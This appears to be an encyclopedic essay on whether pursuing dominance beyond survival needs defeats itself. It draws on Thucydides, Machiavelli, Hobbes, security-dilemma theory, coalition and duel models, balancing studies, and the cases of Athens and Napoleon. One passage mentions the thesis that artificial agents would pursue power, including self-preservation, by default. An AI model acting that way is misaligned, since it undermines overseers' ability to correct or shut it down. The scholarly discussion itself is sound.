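# Does seeking dominance defeat itself? The argument that power beyond what survival needs harms its holder, and the historical evidence

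## What the claim says

Many political thinkers have argued that a ruler, state or company needs enough power to withstand its enemies, but that power beyond this adds little to its safety and may reduce it, for instance by frightening neighbours into an alliance. Others answer that nobody can know in advance how much power will be enough, and that the only safe course is to have more than one's rivals. The dispute is at least 2,400 years old. Scholars of international relations have applied it mostly to states, and it has recently resurfaced over the companies and governments competing to build advanced AI.

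Power here means the ability to achieve outcomes despite resistance, through force, wealth, control of resources or authority over people. Dominance is power so much greater than that of others that its holder can impose terms on them. A holder's survival needs are the amount of power it needs to withstand the threats it would face if it sought no more. The enemies a state would make by expanding therefore don't count towards its survival needs. A neighbour intent on conquest does, so survival needs can rise even when the holder has done nothing to cause it.

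The holder is whoever has the power and bears the harm. Each use of the claim needs to name the holder, because the same event can ruin one holder and spare another. Napoleon lost his throne after Waterloo, for example, but the French state survived.

Domination could be bad for the world without being bad for the dominant, so harm to others is a separate question. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, reports the findings of Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk who wrote *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse. Kemp estimates that people under the late Western Roman Empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. An extrapolated trend is weak evidence, but if the estimate is roughly right, Roman rule badly harmed its subjects during centuries in which the Roman state did well. Kemp also argues that collapse, though a catastrophe for elites,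 has often left the wider population better off.

The claim is about means, not morality. On this view, someone who seeks power in order to survive becomes less likely to survive. A pursuit is self-defeating in this sense when it lowers the chance of achieving the goal it was meant to serve. If someone wants to rule for the sake of ruling and accepts the risk, the argument gives them no reason to stop.

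### Three claims that people run together

The mildest version of the claim is that additional power brings diminishing returns in safety. An army that can already repel every likely attacker gains little from one more division. This version is plausible but fairly weak. The extra division does no harm beyond its cost, so a cautious government will still want it if it is cheap.

In a stronger version of the claim, beyond some point, more power makes its holder less likely to survive. Past that point, the extra division would lower the holder's chances of survival even if acquiring it took no resources.

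The remaining version is about seeking power, while the other two are about having it. On this version, pursuing dominance brings on the danger it was meant to avert. This can be true even if dominance is safe once reached, since the seeker may be harmed while pursuing it. A state can also become dominant without much pursuit. As Davide Fiammenghi points out in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), American primacy after the Cold War came from the unexpected collapse of the Soviet Union. A state that gains its lead this way need not have provoked anyone to get it.

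A little arithmetic shows how having and seeking come apart. Let *s* be a holder's chance of survival if it stays as it is, *d* its chance if it reaches dominance, *f* its chance if it tries and fails, and *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Trying makes the holder safer only if

*q·d* + (1 − *q*)·*f* > *s*, which is the same as *q* > (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In an invented example, a holder of power has a 0.90 chance of survival if it stays put, 0.98 if it achieves dominance, and 0.60 if it tries and fails. Dominance is the safest position, but seeking it lowers the holder's chance of survival unless the attempt is at least about 79% likely to succeed. If a rival is also seeking dominance, so that staying put gives only a 0.70 chance, and the other figures stay the same, the attempt improves the holder's chance when it is more than about 26% likely to succeed. Much of the disagreement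 between the two camps is about which of these situations holders are usually in and how far their own attempts push rivals to seek dominance too.

### The possible curves

Each view about having power can be drawn as a curve, with power on the horizontal axis and the chance of survival on the vertical axis. Power must be measured relative to what others have, because a fleet that would have ruled the seas in 1800 would not protect a country against modern navies.

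The curve might rise all the way. Offensive realists hold roughly this view, arguing that a state can guarantee its security only by gathering as much power as possible. A related idea is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes many of those means, including self-preservation, as power-seeking. Alternatively, the curve might rise and then go flat, which is the claim about diminishing returns taken to its limit.

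A state's security might also rise and then fall as its power grows. Fiammenghi quotes Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of international politics, who remarked that too much weakness may invite an attack that greater strength would have deterred, while too much strength may prompt other states to arm and pool their efforts against the strongest state. Scholars usually call that response balancing.

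Fiammenghi proposes a fourth shape. He measures power by a state's aggregate capabilities relative to others and security by its probability of survival. He argues that security rises with power, falls once allies defect and opponents mobilise, and rises again when the state is so strong that no coalition could beat it and the rest come to terms. As a first approximation, he puts the start of the fall for European land powers at about a third of the military resources in the system. The second rise should in principle begin at half, where the state outweighs all the others combined, but he puts it at about 45% because running an alliance takes resources and its members never use their full combined strength.

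If this curve is right, a state near the first peak does best to stay there, and one in the trough has to choose between retreating and pushing on to the far side. The same dangers could therefore support either restraint or an all-out bid for dominance, depending on how much power the state already has and how wide the trough is.

Unless someone fixes the curve's thresholds before looking at the outcomes, no history could count against the theory. A strong state that fell can be placed in the trough, and one that survived can be placed before or beyond it. Fiammenghi makes a similar complaint about realism, his own school, in which balancing confirms one version of the theory and lasting hegemony confirms another. He responds by putting numbers on the thresholds, but he concedes that the one-third figure may look arbitrary and that scholars may have to work out the turning point separately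 for each system of states. The dispute is therefore about where the curve bends as well as which curve is right. Knowing that a turning point exists gives a ruler little guidance if no one can say within a factor of two where it is.

### Pericles, Machiavelli and Hobbes

The early statements are worth reading closely, partly because writers on both sides can claim them.

By 430 BC, the second year of Athens's war with Sparta, the enemy had invaded the countryside, plague had broken out in the city, and the citizens blamed Pericles for urging them to fight. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, gives him a speech in reply. Pericles tells the Athenians that their fleet can go where it pleases and no king or nation can stop it. But he also warns that ruling others has made them hated, and that they cannot escape the danger by giving up the empire. He says their rule has become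 a tyranny and, in Richard Crawley's translation, that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe". He rebukes citizens who would prefer a quieter role, telling them, in Charles Foster Smith's version, that "men of peace are not safe unless flanked by men of action".

Pericles concedes that the empire made enemies, and he argues that Athens must keep it because of them. If he is right, a state needs more power to survive as it conquers more. If it then gave up half its power, it would be less safe than when it first had that much, because the people it wronged would still be there. (Fiammenghi disagrees, at least in principle, since he lists retreat among the options of a state past the turning point.) Pericles's argument should be read with some caution, because he was defending a war policy before an angry assembly. He also does not rest his case on survival. He says that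 hatred is short-lived and glory lasts, and that even if Athens must one day yield, as all things decay, people will remember that it ruled more Greeks than any other Greek state. Proof that empire is dangerous would therefore not be much of an objection to him.

In book II, chapter 19 of the *Discourses*, his commentary on the Roman historian Livy written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli argues that acquiring territory tends to ruin ill-governed states. Rome, he says, grew safely because it increased the number of its citizens, took other states as allies instead of subjects, planted colonies to guard new territory, put the spoils into the public treasury and kept its soldiers in training. Republics that conquer without such methods spend more than they gain. He says Venice was far weaker after it acquired Lombardy, as was Florence after it acquired Tuscany. Conquest can also spoil the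 conquerors' habits, as the luxuries of Capua spoiled those of the Roman soldiers stationed there.

Machiavelli distinguishes dominion from strength, and argues that a state adding to its dominions without adding to its strength "must needs be ruined". By the definition above, Venice had more land but less power after it gained Lombardy, so this is not quite a case of too much power. His examples therefore support the claim about pursuing power, since the Venetians sought power and ended up with less of it. They don't show whether a state that grew stronger would be in more danger.

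Machiavelli thinks states must expand, through leagues or by the Roman method, and that those that do otherwise will find "death and destruction". Other states will not leave a republic alone just because it leaves them alone, and if it has no enemies abroad it will find them at home. He allows one exception, the free towns of Germany, which had lived for a long time within narrow borders. By his account, they could be content with what they needed to survive because the Emperor above them, though weak himself, had enough prestige to mediate their quarrels, and because a nearby enemy kept each town united.

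Thomas Hobbes turned that observation into a general theory in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He explains this desire mostly by the need for security, though people often read the remark as being about greed. A man who could be content with moderate power may still seek more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Hobbes does allow that kings, at least, can reach security. Once they have made their power safe with laws at home and wars abroad, a new desire follows, in some of them for "fame from new conquest". He says openly that this pursuit of power beyond survival needs has a different motive.

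Chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* shows why the distinction between the power survival needs and power beyond it may help nobody. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone has grounds for fear. The most reasonable precaution is to strike first and master as many people as one can, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Hobbes regards this as self-preservation. He then adds that a few people enjoy conquest and carry it "farther than their security requires". Because of them, even people who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defence alone, so everyone needs more power to survive.

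If each of them does what is prudent for himself, all of them are ruined. Hobbes writes in chapter 14 that while everyone keeps the right to take whatever seems useful, nobody can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". He argues that a person should give up this right when others are willing to do the same, but has no duty to go first, since he would be offering himself as prey. Hobbes also thought the argument was weaker for states than for individuals. He compares kings to gladiators with weapons drawn, but says that their subjects' industry continues behind the frontiers, so the misery of individuals living without law does not follow. Even on Hobbes's account, then, one cannot apply the argument to larger holders of power without checking how vulnerable they are.

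### What evidence would count

All three writers argue from examples, but it is harder than it looks to say what an example proves. The claim compares the chance of survival a holder had with its actual power and the chance it would have had with less, at the same time and among the same rivals, and historians can observe only the first.

A list of fallen empires doesn't show that power harmed them, because nearly all old states have fallen, including weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all weak states disappear within 150 years and half of all strong ones within 250. History would then contain many fallen empires even though power had helped states last longer. Testing the claim requires knowing the rate at which comparable weak states fell, which is harder to establish because they left less evidence behind.

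Wismayer describes Kemp's catalogue of 300 states over five millennia, in which a state's risk of ending seems to rise for about its first 200 years and then stays high. Large empires take time to grow, so they tend to be old, and anyone who compares states without accounting for age will attribute some of the effect of age to power. Kemp believes that domineering states contain the causes of their own demise. But he also says that the states in his catalogue have in common a dominance hierarchy, with one person or group on top through violence. If they all share that feature, the catalogue alone cannot show that the hierarchy shortened their lives.

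It is better to compare one holder of power with itself at different times. Fiammenghi judges that France was most secure in 1739–40, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, and increasingly at risk in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe. Germany was at the centre of a network of pacts in 1887; by 1905 it was much stronger but less secure. These comparisons are the right kind of evidence, but they are only suggestive because other things changed between the dates. Bismarck, who had built Germany's network of pacts, left office in 1890, and a clumsier foreign policy could have isolated Germany however strong it was. How secure each state was is also a historian's judgement, since no record shows a state's probability of survival.

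States arm themselves when they feel threatened, and threatened states are the most likely to be attacked, so arms and disaster would go together even if the arms helped. The most useful cases are therefore ones where a holder's power changed for reasons unrelated to the dangers it faced, such as a rival's collapse, or where a holder could have taken more and declined. Britain, for example, sought no territory on the continent in 1814–15, though it did strengthen its position at sea. It did well afterwards, but being an island with the best navy in the world may also explain that.

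Where no clean comparison exists, one can still check the steps between gaining power and being harmed by it. If power endangers its holder by turning others against it, those others should have armed or formed alliances after the holder's rise, and should have given that rise as their reason in their own documents.

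## Why rivals combine against the strongest

A state that gains power ends up less safe only if its rivals' response reduces its safety by more than the new power increased it. That depends on how strongly each rival responds and how many respond together.

### The security dilemma

Even states that want nothing from each other can end up in an arms race. John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group that lives beside others with no authority above them has reason to fear attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group in turn. Hobbes had explained why everyone must arm partly by pointing to a few people who love conquest, but in Herz's version uncertainty about the neighbours is enough to make groups arm.

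Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states, unlike householders who put bars on their windows, can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and stop their trade. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring British troops nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but German colonies and merchant ships were already vulnerable to the British navy.

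Officials often fail to consider how the other side will react. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no less safe. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

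He argues that governments which don't understand the dilemma think the only drawback of arms is the expense, so when in doubt they buy more. They also treat a rival's protests as evidence of bad intentions. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". But governments can also give the dilemma too much weight. In the 1930s the British believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War.

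### How strongly a rival responds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. One measure of this is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it.

Call that amount *r*. A simple model assumes that *r* is the same for both sides, that the same arms serve for attack and defence, and that nothing else affects safety. If one state adds a dollar's worth of arms, its rival must add *r* dollars' worth to be as safe as it was before. That response reduces the first state's safety by *r* × *r*, so its net gain is 1 − *r*². If *r* is 0.5, the first state keeps three-quarters of the safety it gained. If *r* is 1.5, its net gain is −1.25, so it would have been safer adding no arms. Against a single rival, arming defeats itself in this model only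 when attack has the advantage.

The balance between attack and defence also affects whether a state gains by striking first. In 1914, European leaders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation and win quickly, so each crisis gave them a reason to start the war before someone else did. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis thinks that if they had understood the weapons they already had, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Nuclear weapons have an effect similar to that of strong defences, even though no defence against them works, because a state that can retaliate after any attack does not need to match each increase in its rival's arsenal.

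Jervis's second variable is whether others can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortifications and early-warning systems protect a country without letting it invade anyone, so a state that buys only these gives its neighbours little reason to respond. The distinction is often unclear, because weapons that seem defensive can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons that covered the battlefield.

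States also infer a rival's intentions from how much power it has. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked of the arms, "what then did she want them for?" Power beyond what survival needs can thus create enemies directly, because observers take the surplus as a sign of aggression. Chamberlain's inference about Hitler was correct, but Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they threaten others and so misread the response.

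Combining the two variables gives four situations. The most dangerous is one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can distinguish offensive from defensive arms, so states that only want to keep what they have must behave like aggressors. The safest is one in which defence has the advantage and the arms can be told apart. If attack has the advantage but the arms differ, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning of aggression. If defence has the advantage but the arms look alike, states still alarm each other, but only mildly. Jervis thinks this last situation comes closest to most periods of history. If he is right, arming against one rival has usually made a state somewhat safer, though less than it hoped.

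Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma varies this much. He argues that great powers are always subject to it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Other critics say that nearly every weapon can be used for attack or defense, and that leaders in the same period disagree about which has the advantage. The events of 1914 partly support the critics, because a mistaken belief about the balance drove policy. A government that can't tell whether *r* is above or below 1 can't use it to decide when to stop arming, even if historians can later use it to explain what went wrong.

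### From one rival to several

A state gains much less from arming when several rivals respond. If *n* rivals each add enough arms to restore their own safety, and all those arms threaten the first state, its net gain is 1 − *n* × *r*². With *r* at 0.5, four rivals cancel the gain and a fifth makes the state less safe than before it armed. Arming can therefore defeat its own purpose even when defence has the advantage, provided that the state's rivals all see it as the enemy.

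Waltz expected this kind of balancing once a state became too strong. He treated power as a means to security, whereas the earlier realist Hans Morgenthau had described the rational statesman as always striving for more of it. Waltz thought sensible leaders try to have an appropriate amount of power, a view scholars call defensive realism. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer doubt that leaders can know how much is appropriate.

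Stephen Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, gave two reasons for a state to join the weaker side rather than the likely winner. First, a state that allies with the dominant power must trust in its "continued benevolence", and if that trust is misplaced, there may be no one left to help. Allies that cannot easily dominate it are safer. Second, a newcomer tends to have more influence on the weaker side, which needs it more.

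Walt then amended Waltz's theory in *The Origins of Alliances*, where he argued that states combine against threats and not simply against power. How threatening a state appears depends on its total strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Two equally strong states may therefore provoke very different responses.

Under the amendment, a powerful state can avoid making enemies by, for example, choosing arms that are poor at conquest or showing restraint. But a reputation for aggression is hard to lose. After 1871 Bismarck wanted other powers to help him preserve the status quo, but Jervis says that mistrust from his earlier wars made this harder. Distance also doesn't protect a state that keeps expanding. Once Britain held India, it had to consider Russia a neighbour. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years he found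 "a new sphere which we have got to guard", each supposedly protecting the gateways of India and each further from India. On Walt's account, conquest can make a state threatening to countries that previously had little to do with it.

### Four players with power 3, 4, 5 and *x*

Walt's argument leaves it unclear why weaker states would combine against the strongest, since the strongest of those that remain could then turn on its partners. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, addresses this problem. It models politics without institutions that protect the losers, so the holder of power is a person or a faction.

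Each player has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. The same rule then applies among the survivors, so those with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate the rest. Players want first to survive, and then to have as large a share as possible of the surviving group's power.

The paper calls a group self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both powerful enough to eliminate the other members and itself self-enforcing. Because the definition is recursive, one applies it to the smallest groups first. A single player is always self-enforcing. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal, since otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's power and can eliminate the weaker.

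Three players form a self-enforcing group if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could get rid of the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would be the next victim. Players with power 3, 4 and 5 form such a group, since 5 is less than 3 + 4.

Now a fourth player joins with power *x*, leaving aside values that produce ties. Of the self-enforcing groups that have a majority, the one with the least total power ends up ruling, because its members get the largest shares.

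| Power of the fourth player | Who survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3, 4 and 5 | The fourth player is too weak to hold any trio together. In a trio with 3 and 4, for example, the 4 would outweigh the other two. |
| Between 1 and 5 | 3, 4 and *x* | This trio is self-enforcing and has a majority. Its total power is below 12, so 3 and 4 prefer it to a trio with 5. |
| Between 5 and 12 | 3, 4 and 5 | They have a majority, and any trio that included *x* would total more than 12 and leave its other members with smaller shares. |
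| Above 12 | *x* alone | The fourth player outweighs everyone else combined. |

A player that grew from 4.5 to 6 units of power would go from surviving to being eliminated, even though the others had not changed. If it could jump straight from 4.5 to 13, it would rule alone. The model therefore produces the rise, fall and second rise in security that Fiammenghi proposed for states. The fall begins when the fourth player has 5 of 17 units, or 29% of all power, and ends when it has exactly half. The 29% is close to Fiammenghi's one-third, but this is partly a coincidence, because the fall begins when the fourth player overtakes the strongest of the others, and that percentage depends on how much power the others are given.

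The paper also considers rules under which a simple majority is not enough. Suppose eliminating anyone takes more than two-thirds of the total power, which roughly represents an advantage for defence. If the fourth player were eliminated, players 4 and 5 could then eliminate player 3, since they would have 9 of the remaining 12 units. They would be a stable pair, because 5 is less than two-thirds of 9 and so neither could eliminate the other. Player 3 foresees this and refuses to join them, and without player 3 they are too weak to eliminate the fourth player. Under this rule, a fourth player with any power above 5 survives. The danger of being strongest therefore depends heavily on how easy it is to destroy someone, as Jervis's argument would suggest.

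### A duel between three shooters

An old puzzle shows that the strongest can be in danger even if nobody forms an alliance. Three people fight a duel. The best shot always hits, the second hits 80% of the time and the worst 50%. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing one shot until only one is alive. Anyone may miss on purpose.

In a three-way duel, the two better marksmen aim at each other, since each would rather face the worst marksman next. The worst marksman does best by firing into the air while both of the others are alive. If he killed one, the other would have the next shot at him, but if he waits until one has killed the other, he gets the next shot at the survivor.

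The best shooter fires before the second-best half of the time and kills him. The other half of the time, the second-best fires first. He misses 20% of the time, and the best shooter then kills him. So the best shooter beats the second-best with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. He then has to survive one shot from the worst shooter, who hits half the time, so his overall chance of surviving is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

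The second-best shot kills the best with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second-best then faces the worst shot, who fires first. If *w* is the worst shot's chance of winning from there, *w* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × *w*, so *w* = 5/9. The second-best therefore survives the duel with probability 0.4 × 4/9, or 17.8%. Since the best shot survives 30% of the time, the worst survives the remaining 52.2%.

The worst shot is the most likely to survive, but the second-best does worse than the best, so the puzzle doesn't support a simple rule that less power is safer. The puzzle also assumes a fight to the death, and its result would mean little if all three could fire into the air and go home. The coalition model's assumption is less extreme, since its three survivors can leave each other alone.

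### When the assumptions fail

Both models assume that the players know each other's strength, that promises are not binding, and that the players' efforts fall on the same target. In the coalition model, the players agree on a victim. In the other, the two better shots need no agreement, because each knows who shoots best and therefore whom to aim at.

Binding promises would help the strong. Suppose the fourth player in the coalition model has a power of 7. Together with player 3 it would have a majority of 10 of the 19 units, and player 3 would have a larger share of the pair's power than it would in a trio with players 4 and 5. Player 3 refuses only because the stronger partner would eliminate it next. If the stronger player could guarantee not to, the two would join forces and both survive. In the duel, if the two better shots could bind themselves to kill the worst shot first, the best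 shot's chance of surviving would rise from 30% to 43% and the second-best's from 17.8% to about 55%, while the worst shot's would fall to 2%. Without enforcement, whichever of the two had the first opportunity would break the truce.

States have no court to enforce their promises, but they can sometimes make a promise more credible by giving up the means to break it. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Jervis explains that this made it harder for either country to attack the other. Such restraints can lapse, however, and the two countries were at war by the end of 1941.

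Uncertainty about a state's power could help or harm that state. If the others in the coalition model cannot tell whether a player has 4.5 or 6 units, they may wait to find out, and by then the player may have passed 12. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* considers the value of delay as one factor in how states respond to a possible threat. But a state that looks stronger than it is may cause others to form a coalition that it is too weak to resist.

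Free-riding weakens the response too. If others will stop the strongest state, each rival would rather leave it to them. The worst shot in the duel does this, which is why he survives so often. Free-riding is harder when everyone's help is essential. In the coalition model, players 4 and 5 cannot form a majority without player 3 once the fourth player has more than 6 units, so none of the three can stay out and still expect the others to succeed. Each of twenty small states, by contrast, can reasonably think its own contribution won't matter.

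Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, linked this behaviour to Jervis's first variable. When leaders think defence has the advantage, they expect other states to hold out against an aggressor, so they leave the fighting to those states, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. When leaders think attack has the advantage, they believe they must save an ally from defeat and will follow it into war, as the European powers did in 1914. An advantage for defence therefore protects a rising state by making each rival less afraid and by tempting rivals to rely on each other to oppose it.

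Some states go further and join the strongest, which scholars call bandwagoning. According to Wikipedia's *Balance of threat*, Walt holds that states generally ally against a threat, but that very weak ones are more likely to side with it to protect themselves. A small state next to a much stronger one may be too weak to affect the outcome, and it will suffer first if it resists. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), argued that states also join the stronger side for a share of the spoils, which they may do even when they don't feel threatened.

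The coalition model leaves little room for weak states to side with the strongest because it treats defeat as elimination. A dominant state may instead let weaker states survive in exchange for tribute or obedience, and a weak state could prefer those terms to a war it might lose. If enough states accept, each one that joins strengthens the leader and makes resistance less promising for the next, so a growing lead could attract followers rather than provoke opposition. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often rivals have actually combined.

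## Whether coalitions stopped the strongest states

Quite a lot of states have stayed dominant for long periods, though hardly any in modern Europe. Few would have done so if the boldest form of the claim about balancing were true. Waltz stated it in 1988: "In international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

### Europe, the oceans and the ancient world

Jack Levy and William Thompson first tested the idea in Europe, where it originated. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002), they noted that scholars had rarely if ever checked systematically whether states balance against concentrations of power. Their finished study, published in 2005, covers 1495 to 1999. They estimated what share of the great powers' military strength the leading land power held at different times, then checked whether other great powers had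 allied against it.

Other great powers usually combined against a land power that came close to dominating Europe, but not systematically against a leading state with less power, according to the summary in Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). The change came when the leading state held roughly a third of total capabilities, which is also about where Fiammenghi thinks a state's security begins to fall.

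Historians usually count only about five serious bids to dominate Europe in five centuries: the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany twice. Counting each year separately overstates the evidence, because ten years of war against Napoleon are not ten independent tests. Some of the causation may also run from coalitions to strength, since a state that is already fighting several enemies will raise a larger army and so look strongest when a coalition exists.

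The historian Paul Schroeder reached a different conclusion from much of the same history. Even the critics who answered him in *Correspondence* (1995) accepted his evidence that states, in the aggregate, do not balance. Schroeder examined how individual states behaved, and many of them hid from the strongest state or joined it. Levy and Thompson asked whether some coalition eventually formed against a near-hegemon. Both results can be true, because a coalition can form late, with a few members, after most states have avoided the fight for years.

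At sea, Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found nearly the opposite of the European pattern. When naval power was more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state were fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. The paper's explanation is that armies can cross a frontier, occupy a country and depose its government, while navies mostly protect trade. It cites Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on other people's freedom. People in India or Ireland might have disagreed with Angell, who was British, but the theory concerns how other great powers react, and Britain rarely threatened to conquer them.

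All of this evidence comes from Europe and the global system that grew out of it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that scholars built balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so more European evidence could refute it but not show that it holds elsewhere. They and their colleagues therefore studied eight cases from other systems, including the Assyrian Near East, classical Greece, ancient India, China before its unification, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They examined whether states mostly balanced against a potential hegemon and whether power usually stayed divided among several states.

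*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) concluded that the record does not support any theory that expects state systems to tend towards balance. Rivals often failed to cooperate because each hoped another would resist the conqueror, or because they recognised the danger too late. Conquerors that could govern and tax what they had taken kept growing. Systems were more likely to stay divided among several powers when they expanded to include new states.

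This study is limited too, because it has only eight cases and each relies on a specialist's judgement about what rulers feared, in some cases more than two thousand years ago. The conclusion also depends on whether one counts how each system ended or how many years it stayed balanced. China had many independent states for centuries before one conquered the rest, so its history can count as either a long balance or an eventual failure to balance.

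The studies suggest that balancing depends heavily on setting. Levy and Thompson think the arrangements of modern Europe and its maritime offshoot probably do not generalise. One plausible reason is that Britain and Russia, at Europe's edges, were very hard for a continental conqueror to reach, and either could keep fighting after the states in the middle had given in. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on balancing in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thought realists might be able to save a weak version of the theory. In a later summary, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he says that the stronger versions cannot be reconciled with the evidence.

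These studies count alliances and record who ended up dominant, but they don't show whether the strongest state would have been safer with less power. The four cases that follow can show how dominance failed and whether the holder had a better option, but not how often dominance fails, because all four ended badly.

### Athens

By the 470s BC Athens probably had the best navy in Greece. It led a voluntary alliance, now called the Delian League, whose members supplied ships or money for the war against Persia. Over the next few decades Athens turned most of these allies into subjects. When Naxos and Thasos tried to leave, Athens forced them back in. It moved the league's treasury to Athens, probably in 454 BC, and kept collecting tribute after the fighting with Persia had largely stopped.

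Sparta and its allies went to war with Athens in 431 BC. Thucydides thought the truest cause was Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power, though he says people rarely mentioned it openly. The public complaints concerned Athens's treatment of Corinth, Potidaea and Megara. His account is therefore good evidence of balancing only if he, an Athenian general, judged Spartan motives correctly. He probably did, since Sparta's allies had been warning it about Athens for some time.

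The coalition fought Athens for ten years without defeating it, and the peace of 421 BC left the Athenian empire mostly intact. Then in 415 BC the Athenians sent more than 130 warships to conquer Sicily. Syracuse, the main target, posed little immediate danger to them. Alcibiades, who promoted the expedition, argued that an empire cannot choose where to stop and must keep growing or be ruled by others.

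Two years later Athens had lost the entire force and a second one sent to help. Many of its subjects revolted. Persia, which had stayed out of the war until then, began paying for a Spartan fleet. Athens still held on until Sparta destroyed its last navy in 405 BC and starved the city into surrender the following spring.

Athens gave up its empire, its long walls and all but twelve of its ships. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. By 395 BC Corinth and Thebes were fighting alongside Athens against Sparta, which had become the strongest state in Greece. This reversal is better evidence of balancing than anything Thucydides says about motives, because the same states opposed first one leading state and then the other within ten years.

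Pericles had advised the Athenians to add nothing to their empire while the war lasted, and Thucydides believed they would have won if they had listened. Thucydides may have given Pericles too much credit, but keeping the peace of 421 would probably have preserved the empire for longer. It took the disaster in Sicily to bring in Persian money and set off the largest revolts. The case of Athens therefore supports the claim that seeking more power can ruin a state. It gives less support to the claim that Athens already had too much power, since with that power the city had survived a decade of war against Sparta's coalition.

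### Napoleon's France

In 1802 France held Belgium and the west bank of the Rhine, and even Britain had made peace with it. No enemy was in a position to invade. Napoleon then took the crown of Italy, annexed Genoa, reorganised Germany and later put his brothers on the thrones of Holland, Westphalia and Spain. Britain, Austria and Russia formed a coalition in 1805, and Prussia fought him in 1806. He defeated all three continental powers.

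The defeated states then joined the victor, which does not fit Waltz's prediction very well. Russia became Napoleon's ally in 1807, and when he invaded Russia in 1812, Austria and Prussia sent troops to fight on his side. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that continental states may join a potential hegemon because they also have to fear their neighbours. A state that opposes the hegemon has fewer resources to use against hostile neighbours, who may ally with the hegemon themselves. Joining the hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes domination more likely. Frendem thinks states compare these risks, and reports that European cases from 1683 to 1913 support this view. For Prussia after 1806, a simpler explanation is that French troops were occupying the country.

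Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, and Prussia changed sides early in 1813. His enemies then made or hinted at a series of peace offers, each worse for him than the one before.

| When | What France would have kept | What Napoleon did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1813, at Prague | The Rhine frontier and much of its influence in Italy, in return for giving up Poland, the Adriatic coast and parts of northern Germany | He refused, and Austria joined the coalition. |
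| November 1813, from Frankfurt | Everything up to the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees | He gave an evasive reply and accepted only after the allies had hardened their terms. |
| February and March 1814, at Châtillon | Roughly the frontiers of 1792 | He held out for more after winning several battles, and abdicated in April. |

Historians disagree about how sincere the offers were. Britain would have been very reluctant to leave Antwerp in French hands, and Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, may have wanted Napoleon to refuse so that Austria could justify going to war. Still, if Napoleon had accepted in the summer of 1813, Austria would have found it harder to join the coalition, and he badly needed to keep Austria out.

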